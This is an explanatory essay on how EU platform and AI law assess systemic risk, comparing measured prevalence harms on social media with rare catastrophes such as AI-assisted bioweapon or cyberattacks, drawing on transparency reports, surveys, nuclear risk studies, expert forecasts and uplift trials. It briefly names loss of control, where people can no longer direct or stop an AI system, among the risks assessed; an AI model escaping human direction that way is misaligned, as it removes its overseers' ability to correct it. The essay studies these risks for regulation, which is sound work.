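# Widespread small harms and rare catastrophes in regulatory risk assessment

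## Two kinds of harm under one legal duty

Regulatory risk assessment is the practice of estimating what harm a product or activity may do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, so that a company or public authority can decide how to respond. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemicals and food have relied on it for decades. The European Union extended it to the largest online platforms in a 2022 law and to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in a 2024 law. Both laws use the term "systemic risk" for harms that have little in common. A video app may cause millions of teenagers to lose some sleep. An AI model may, with a small and disputed probability, help someone build a biological weapon. The companies responsible must assess both harms by their probability and severity.

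### Prevalence harms and catastrophic events

A prevalence harm consists of many small events, each minor or moderate, whose total an assessor can estimate by counting or sampling. A feed that keeps minors scrolling past midnight causes this kind of harm, because each lost hour matters little but a great many are lost. AI models can cause it too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a leading language model whose systematically biased output distorts decisions in hiring, lending and content moderation wherever firms have built on it.

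A catastrophic event is a single event, or a tightly linked chain of events, that is rare and extremely severe. The usual AI example is a model that gives a small group the missing steps for making a pathogen, which the group then releases. Obvious examples are fewer for platforms. One would be a recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees next) spreading a false rumour about a minority to millions of people within hours, leading to a massacre.

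A prevalence harm consists of millions of small events, whereas a catastrophe is a single enormous one. The small events are largely independent, since one teenager's bad night does not cause another's, so random variation averages out across the population and the yearly total barely changes. The deaths in a catastrophe share a cause, so they happen together or not at all. If an assessor finds that a feed does harm, the platform can change the feed and reduce next year's total, but nobody can recall a pathogen that spreads by itself. Surveys and platform logs can also capture thousands of the small events, while there are no recorded AI-assisted pandemics to study.

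These features usually go together, but not always. Images of child sexual abuse circulate in numbers that a platform can count, yet every case is serious. Cyber offence can mean ten thousand small frauds or one failed power grid. Small harms may also not be independent of one another, since a change to the feed reaches every teenage user on the same day. Hacker and colleagues also distinguish harms that merely add up from collective harms, which exceed the sum of the individual losses because some social or institutional function collapses. A flood of false stories could cause either kind.

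### The duty on platforms

The platform rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Its heaviest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of the service. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must be proportionate to the risks, "taking into consideration their severity and probability" (Article 34(1), as quoted in the teaching slides of LSE Law, 2023). The recitals, the law's explanatory preamble, add criteria for severity. Article 35 requires providers to reduce the risks they have found, and Article 37 subjects them to audits.

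Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Most of the risks on this list are prevalence harms, and the duty is suited to them. The trade outlet PPC Land explains that it applies to a platform's systems, not to individual posts. A single illegal post is a matter for content moderation, while systemic risk concerns whether the recommender system, the advertising auction and the interface together spread such posts at scale. But the list also includes public security, so a platform that ignored the massacre in the example above would have assessed only part of what Article 34 covers.

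### The duty on AI models

Article 3(2) of the AI Act, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, gives a general definition of risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. An assessor could combine the two by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its size and summing over all outcomes, which gives the expected harm. But the definition also doesn't rule out looking at severity first and considering probability only for harms below some ceiling. Readers of the Act easily mistake a combination for a product. Hacker and colleagues, for example, cite Article 3(2) for a "combination" and call it "that product" in the next sentence.

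Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a risk that meets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build with it. Recital 110 of the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 110*) lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples of systemic risk, alongside the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

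According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack.

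Article 55 is short, but a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025 gives providers more detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it; xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part that deals with systemic risk. From here on, "Code of Practice" refers only to that chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote and which appears in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

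Appendix 1.4 of the Code names four specified risks, which every signatory must assess for every model the chapter covers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

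CBRN weapons and loss of control are clearly catastrophic risks. Harmful manipulation looks more like a source of widespread small harms, and cyber offence can be either. For all four, signatories must set capability tiers to help decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Signatories must also draw up their own list of risks beyond the four, and the Code's examples range from major accidents to public mental health, false content and non-consensual intimate images. The characteristics that Samwald and colleagues list as contributing to systemic risk are just as mixed. One is that the risk grows with the model's reach, as prevalence harms do. Another is "asymmetric impact", where a small number of actors or events causes disproportionate damage, which is close to a definition of a catastrophic event.

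### Where the two laws differ

The DSA does not define systemic risk. It has only the list in Article 34 and the threshold of 45 million users. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who object that, without a core concept, political pressure and negotiation by the platforms can influence how the list is interpreted. They still think the DSA handles systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Their main objection to the AI Act is its requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

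How much that requirement excludes depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, a category of risk counts only if older models do not present it. Hardly anything would qualify, since older models can also assist a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign. On a loose reading, a risk counts if the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if every other model has it too. Text generation would be such a capability, so large-scale discrimination and the false statements that models invent would count. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a reading this open, but they reluctantly conclude that the Act and the Commission's guidelines support one in between, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. A risk that is about the same in both does not count as systemic, however high it is in absolute terms.

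This is a serious filter for prevalence harms. Invented facts might hurt more people in total than any other flaw in AI models, but if last year's models invent facts just as often, the AI Act's systemic-risk regime excludes the harm before anyone has estimated its probability or severity. Help with a biological weapon remains covered as long as newer models give significantly more of it. The Code also leans toward extreme risks. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on those risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights, which might be more likely to appear now and to affect many vulnerable people. The compromise includes fundamental rights among the general types of risk but not among the four specified ones, and Hacker and colleagues doubt whether providers will give them much attention in practice.

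The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code defended the narrow scope in a statement published alongside it, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, and they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislator may have good reasons to limit a regime to a few firms, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement. But they object to putting the limit inside the definition of the risk, where it implies that other models cannot cause systemic harm. Their objection seems right, because practical grounds can justify a decision about whom to regulate first but have no bearing on how large a harm is.

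The two laws also apply to some of the same products. The AI model Grok produced non-consensual intimate images at scale, and X, a platform under the DSA, carried them, so the harm depended on both the model and the platform. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, compliance with the DSA's risk rules is presumed to be enough for models built into very large platforms, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. So although the DSA tilts towards prevalence harms and the AI Act towards catastrophic events, an assessor under either law may have to deal with both kinds of harm.

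### The common procedure

Assessors in this field follow roughly the same steps whatever the harm. They identify how a service or model could do damage, then estimate how probable and how severe each harm would be. They combine the two estimates into a score, often with a risk matrix, a grid that converts a likelihood category and a severity category into one rating. If the score exceeds a limit, they mitigate the risk and rate what remains. The risk before safeguards is called the inherent risk, and the risk after them is the residual risk. Article 34 of the DSA leaves the method largely to the platform. The Code is more explicit. In it, Samwald and colleagues ask for an estimate of probability and severity for each systemic risk, and they accept a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix or a full probability distribution. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks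 acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must take measures and start the assessment again.

### Harm A and Harm B

Two invented cases illustrate what each of these steps does. Their figures do not describe any real platform or model. The unit is the healthy life-year, which is one year of life in full health.

Harm A is a prevalence harm and is almost certain to happen. Every year, 5 million minors each lose 0.002 healthy life-years, or about 17.5 hours, from using a platform.

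5,000,000 × 0.002 = 10,000 life-years a year

Harm B is a catastrophe that kills 250,000 people, each of whom loses 40 healthy life-years, for a total of 10 million life-years lost. In any year, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an AI model contributes to such a catastrophe.

1/1,000 × 250,000 × 40 = 10,000 expected life-years a year

The two harms have the same expected size but differ in how the losses are distributed. Over a century, if nothing changes, Harm A causes the loss of very nearly 1 million life-years. Harm B also averages 1 million, but the loss in any actual century would be far from that average. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the disaster never happens and no life-years are lost, and about a 10 per cent chance that it happens at least once and 10 million or more are lost. A regulator who monitored Harm B for an entire career would most probably never see the disaster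 occur.

The argument for treating A and B alike is that favouring either one saves fewer life-years on average. If a regulator spends more to save one expected life-year in B than in A, it could save more by moving money from B to A, and the reverse is true if it favours A. The argument against is that the average doesn't capture everything that matters about B. If the catastrophe in B happens, a quarter of a million people die, no one can undo it, and society may not get enough further tries for the average to be a useful guide. Someone could also argue that A deserves priority because its victims are certain to exist and are children.

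Whether a regulator should treat Harm A and Harm B alike is a separate question from whether its tools do. A scoring method might rank the two far apart without a defensible reason, or rank them equally when there are good reasons to distinguish them.

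## How widespread harms are counted

The description of Harm A gave both figures, 5 million minors and 0.002 healthy life-years lost by each. A real assessor has to work out both numbers from what happens on a platform. For harmful content, the work starts with a random sample of content views, where a view is one appearance of a post or video on one person's screen. Reviewers decide whether the content in each sampled view violates the platform's rules, and the share of views that do is the prevalence.

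prevalence = violating views ÷ all views

Suppose a platform has 10 billion views a day and a prevalence of 0.05 per cent.

10,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000,000 violating views a day

The assessor must next estimate how many people were exposed and how heavily, because the 5 million views could come from 5 million people who saw one such post each or from 50,000 who saw a hundred each. The assessor then makes a dose-response estimate, which relates the amount a person sees to the effect on that person, such as an hour's less sleep or a higher chance of an eating disorder. The total harm is the number of people multiplied by the effect on each and by how bad that effect is. Platforms publish a good deal about view counts but very little about the later steps.

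### The figures that platforms publish

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the formula above and gives a separate figure for each type of violation. It counts views because a single post may reach nobody or a million people. For some violations it uses stratified sampling, which means sampling more heavily where they are likely, for instance in Groups if they are more common there than in the main feed. Meta states the result as a range with 95 per cent confidence. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, the sample contains too few examples for a proper estimate, so Meta gives only an upper limit. The figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 per cent of views, but they leave out private messages, where an adult grooming a child is likely to write.

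Google's *Transparency Report* contains a similar measure for YouTube, the violative view rate, which is the estimated share of views in a quarter that go to videos breaking any of the site's rules except those on spam. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72 per cent at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09 per cent at the end of 2024. The figures below for Meta's services come from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

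| Service and violation | Quarter | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | Q2 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | Q2 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| YouTube, all violations except spam | Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

YouTube's single figure covers nearly all its rules and Meta's figures cover one rule each, so the table does not rank the services. It also contains no totals. When YouTube first published its rate in 2021, it declined to disclose how many times people had watched the violating videos, NZ Herald reported. The company argued that a percentage better showed how much the problem mattered to the platform as a whole. An assessor estimating harm needs the total, because even 0.08 per cent of a platform's views can be a very large number.

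The sampling itself is sound. Barnett (2021) reviewed it in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, which Google commissioned and paid for. Software scores each video by how likely it is to break the rules, and YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, with a fifth for videos not yet scored. YouTube samples the riskier bands at a higher rate, then weights the results by each band's actual share of views. Barnett modelled a day on which YouTube samples 4,000 views and the true rate is 0.2 per cent. The estimate had a standard deviation (its typical distance from the truth) of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Averaging 91 such days reduces the standard deviation to about 0.006 points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.01 points for the quarter. YouTube's published margins at the time were about that size.

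Labelling is a bigger source of error, and Barnett did not check the quality of the reviewers' decisions. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. The new estimate was far outside the earlier range, which allowed only for random sampling error. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples.

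Rare violations make labelling errors worse. Suppose 0.05 per cent of views really do break the rules. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these but also wrongly mark 1 in 2,000 harmless views, they will measure a prevalence of 0.095 per cent, almost double the truth. An assessor who knows both error rates can undo the damage with a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

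*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that produces daily estimates, with an optional correction for label error. A large language model labels the content, following a prompt that subject experts have reviewed, and the developers use a "gold set" of reference examples. Meta also plans to use AI tools in its prevalence measurements. Cheaper labels would allow larger samples, but a model that misapplies a rule will do so in every sample, so a larger sample will not remove the error.

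Prevalence also changes when the rules change. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase in the violative view rate as a result. The rate could have risen even if viewers watched no more gambling videos than before.

### Counts of removals and labels

Platforms publish far more figures about what they have done than about what their users have seen. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. They add that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. The figure does not show how common AI-generated videos are, because the number TikTok missed is unknown.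 It also counts videos rather than views, so a video watched by one person adds as much to the total as one watched by a million. Many of the labelled videos are presumably harmless, since a cartoon cat made with AI gets the same label as a faked speech by a politician.

Removal counts have the same weakness, because they depend on both the amount of violating content and the share the platform finds. Suppose users post 10 million violating items in one year and the platform removes half, or 5 million. The next year they post 6 million and it removes 90 per cent, or 5.4 million. Removals rise even though the number of missed items falls from 5 million to 600,000. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, of which 10.9 million were spam. A reader cannot tell from these figures whether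 Facebook had a lot of violating content or was good at finding it.

A high rate of automatic detection can mislead in the same way. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97 per cent before any user complained, up from 23.6 per cent when it began publishing the figure. It acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and called prevalence its most important metric for that reason. The rate is a share of what Facebook removed, so a platform that overlooked most of its hate speech could still have a rate of 97 per cent.

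Meta publishes only the weaker kind of figure for misinformation. In May 2026 it told a committee of the UK Parliament that it could not provide prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for content that breaks its rules, such as bullying (Meta, 2026). It pointed the committee instead to the 1.1 billion fake accounts it had acted against on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly count was 1.4 billion a year earlier and fell as low as 687 million in between. Fake accounts can spread false stories, but these counts don't measure how many false stories people saw.

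Outsiders have tried to measure misinformation directly. *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, covers six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and the prevalence of misinformation and disinformation is one of its five indicators. Science Feedback found consistent results in two measurement periods. Misinformation can therefore be sampled and labelled like other content if someone settles on a definition. That definition will be open to dispute, as are the definitions of bullying and hate speech.

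### What an average leaves out

Meta acknowledges that its metric assumes the impact of violating content is proportional to the number of views. On that assumption, the total harm is the same whether 5 million people see one post each or 50,000 people see a hundred each. But if posts about self-harm do no damage until someone has seen fifty in a day, the first pattern harms nobody and the second harms 50,000 people, even though prevalence is the same in both cases.

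Exposure does seem to be uneven. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok filed under the DSA with internal documents from US lawsuits. According to one Meta presentation, bullying, content about suicide and self-injury, and violence and incitement were each more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. A company could therefore report a low and stable average while the group that Article 34 singles out for protection saw twice as much such content. Plaintiffs' lawyers selected many of these documents to support their case, so they are better evidence of what Meta measured than of the overall situation.

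Prevalence also leaves out anything the rules permit. A recommender system may show an anxious girl hundreds of videos about strict diets, and reviewers who judged each video separately might find that none broke a rule. Recommended accounts can be missed in the same way. The plaintiffs say internal Instagram statistics from 2023 showed that the app had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors within three months. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with any of those profiles, since the danger came from recommending them to children.

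The Brussels Times reports that the EU's Board for Digital Services, in its second annual report on systemic risks, linked interface features and recommender systems to "addiction-like behaviour" in minors. To count compulsive use, an assessor has to record time and behaviour, because there is nothing to label. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta already does this. According to one internal document, 407,000 American teenagers spent more than 28 hours a week on Instagram. According to another, 11.7 per cent of the app's American teenage users, about 1.5 million people, showed at least one sign of problematic use between midnight and 4 a.m., such as checking notifications very often or opening the app repeatedly without engaging with anything. Notifications started a third of minors' sessions in those hours.

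### Asking users what happened to them

Surveys avoid some of these gaps by asking people what they have experienced. In 2021 Meta surveyed about 238,000 Instagram users for its internal Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, asking whether they had had particular experiences on Instagram in the past seven days. The results became public through lawsuits by US states and the testimony of Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director. Among respondents aged 13 to 15, about 19 per cent had seen unwanted nudity, 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances, and 8 per cent had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. About 21 per cent had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Among respondents of all ages, the rates for nudity, advances and self-harm were slightly lower, and about 28 per cent had witnessed bullying.

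Later that year, Meta's public report put bullying and harassment at between 0.05 and 0.06 per cent of views on Instagram. Both figures could be right. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day sees 1,400 in a week, and if 0.05 per cent of views are violations that fall at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,400 ≈ 50 per cent.

A harm can therefore be very rare per view but very common per person. The survey is the more direct measure for a regulator who wants to know how many children experience a harm. It also covers private messages and content that the rules allow.

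Surveys have their own errors. Respondents may misremember when something happened, or call an argument between friends bullying. People who have had a bad week on Instagram may also be more willing to answer. Asking whether someone had an experience doesn't establish how much it mattered, and someone who saw one cruel comment counts the same as someone who saw fifty.

Surveys can also cover users' own perceptions of compulsive use. Chapman and Steinberg mention a survey of Instagram users in nine countries. In that survey, 38 per cent felt they had spent more time on the app than they wanted, and nearly 20 per cent said they had a problem controlling their time.

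### Whether the platform caused the harm

An unwanted sexual advance is a harm in itself, so a count of advances is already a count of harms. But teenagers lost sleep and suffered from depression before there were smartphones, so to include these in the total, an assessor has to show that users would have been better off without the platform. A girl who is on Instagram at 1 a.m. may be awake because of the app, or she may have opened it because she couldn't sleep. Without Instagram, she might have watched television. Chapman and Steinberg cite many studies linking heavy or problematic use to poor sleep, eating disorders, anxiety and depression, but these associations are compatible with either explanation.

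Before 2025, researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times in its early years. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms after Facebook arrived. A committee of the US National Academies nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show social media to be changing adolescents' health across the population. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson then pooled 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (2024) and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has damaged a generation, objected that he had mixed very short experiments with longer ones. People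 who give up an app for a day or two may feel worse because of withdrawal, and Haidt and Rausch found a benefit in the longer experiments.

Much larger experiments have since found a small effect. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and reported the results in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). About 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users took part. The comparison groups deactivated for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than their comparison group, and those who stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

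Because participants were randomly assigned to stay away, that experiment is the best evidence here that the apps themselves make some people feel worse. But all the participants were adults, and a heated election campaign may have made the apps unusually unpleasant. Participants also knew that they had left the platform, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. The experiment could understate the effect, too, because it studied scattered individuals. A 14-year-old who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who are still there, whereas a whole class that quit together might find other ways to meet. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, could in principle test this because it applies to whole groups of friends at once. Meta says that emerging evidence raises serious questions about how well the ban works, though the company has an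 obvious interest in the answer. If many teenagers evade the ban, it will be a poor test of life without social media.

Small effects can add up to a large harm. Suppose that 10 per cent of minors have symptoms bad enough to need help, and that a platform raises everyone's symptoms by 0.06 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the share needing help rises to about 11.1 per cent. Among the 5 million minors of Harm A, that is roughly 55,000 more children needing help, although hardly any individual would notice a shift of that size. This estimate depends on an effect found in adults also applying to minors and being the same for everyone, and either assumption could be badly wrong.

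YouTube measures its violative view rate to within about 10% of its value, apart from labelling errors, but researchers still disagree about whether social media's average effect on teenagers' mental health is greater than zero. If the true loss in Harm A were 0.0002 healthy life-years per minor instead of 0.002, the total would fall from 10,000 life-years a year to 1,000, and the platform could not detect the error by sampling more views.

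## How the probability of a catastrophe is estimated without past cases

An assessor can estimate a widespread small harm by sampling views and surveying users, but a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no cases to sample. If its probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of a decade without it is 0.999^10, or about 99 per cent. If the probability is ten times lower, that chance is about 99.9 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence for one probability over the other.

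Statisticians have a shortcut for records that contain no events, called the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the upper limit on its probability per trial, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the probability p at which an empty record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a death rate of up to 3 per cent. To show that Harm B has a probability below 1 in 1,000 a year, a regulator would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe. A large hospital can perform 3,000 operations quickly, but the regulator gets only one trial a year. The years would also have to be alike, and AI models change too fast to treat even five years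 as repeats of the same trial.

A regulator who used the upper limit as a cautious estimate would neglect Harm A merely because the record was short. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the limit would be 3/30, or 10 per cent a year, which would give Harm B an expected size of 1 million life-years a year instead of 10,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can distort later decisions in this way. It recommends starting from an informative prior, a probability distribution that summarises other available knowledge. For a catastrophe, that knowledge can come from the steps that lead to it, from experts, from experiments or from smaller incidents.

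### Adding up the parts of an accident

In the early 1970s, the US government wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to melt down. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such an accident had never happened. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, a government official, led a three-year project to calculate the probability of a meltdown from other failures that had occurred. The result, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was the first full-scale use of what engineers call probabilistic risk assessment.

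The method relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree runs in the other direction, from a failure such as the loss of cooling back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 100 years, and the reactor then melts down only if both emergency pumps fail. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, the probability of a meltdown is

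1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

Analysts can estimate the probability of a meltdown without having seen one, because pipes and pumps break often enough for their failure rates to be measured. Multiplying these rates gives the chance that several parts fail together, but only if they fail independently. If the calculation gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both pumps, a shared power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000 raises that chance to about 11 in 10,000. A meltdown that requires losing both pumps is then about eleven times as likely, and an analyst who overlooked the shared supply would underestimate the risk even with correct failure rates for the pumps.

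Rasmussen's team had limited data, but the executive summary of its study presented very low accident probabilities with great assurance. After fierce criticism, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC, the group praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and both were factors in the accident.

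The accident restored the study's reputation, but it confirmed the team's list of dangers more than its probability estimates, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of yearly probabilities. The NRC now gives such calculations a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

AI models are harder to divide into parts than reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail, but a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings where no list is complete. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, so the estimate tends to be a lower bound. Unlike pumps, attackers and defenders also adapt to each other. And a model that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with the next, so the steps have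 a common cause, like pumps that share a power supply. Ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs that might be correlated, but most current AI risk models assume no correlations.

### Risk models of AI misuse

The Code of Practice asks providers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them. One candidate comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, each based on the same four quantities:

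expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these quantities for attackers without AI, using case studies, threat reports and expert review. Then they estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on standard tests. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in 2025 increased the expected damage.

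Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model simulate various cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the calculated increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'.

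Estimates of the harm that would occur without AI are also uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the additional yearly harm from a recent AI model with a reference level of $1 billion, and repeats the calculation for baseline harms of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. The calculation treats additional attacks as a fraction of existing ones, so the tenfold range in the baseline produces a tenfold range in the estimate of additional harm.

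Biological attacks are rarer than cyberattacks, so *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines a few historical cases with expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to do a difficult laboratory task by 10 percentage points, and a separate study of operational risk also gave significant results, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The paper equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the probability gives 1.7 to 2 million deaths per epidemic, so the total depends on an estimate of severity that is as uncertain as the probability. Reviewers arrived at similar median figures, though all of them were highly uncertain.

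### Asking experts

All these models rely on expert judgement where data are lacking. Structured elicitation collects that judgement while limiting the influence of outspoken participants and careless guesses. In the version Murray and colleagues used, each expert privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a meeting led by experienced forecasters, and each privately gave a final estimate.

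The procedure did not remove all the mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of it. Experts whose estimates were far from the group average should have been less confident, but some were hardly less so. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because quantities have no fixed upper limit like the 100 per cent limit on probabilities.

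The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about catastrophe directly in a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent assuming AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the specialists' median was 1.25 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

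Nobody can check these forecasts of epidemics, but the institute could test a related forecast about AI. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That error does not show that the 0.3 per cent estimate is wrong, but it is a reason to doubt how well the participants understood one of the main inputs.

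Some critics reject probability estimates for the most extreme outcomes. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reviews the past events that forecasters have compared to human extinction through AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. It concludes that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The argument is persuasive for extinction, where forecasters have little to rely on except general views about AI. It is weaker against an estimate for Harm B, because researchers can test some of the steps in a biological attack by experiment.

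### Testing one step on people

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

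The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

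Other measures were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI models from mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest average benefit.

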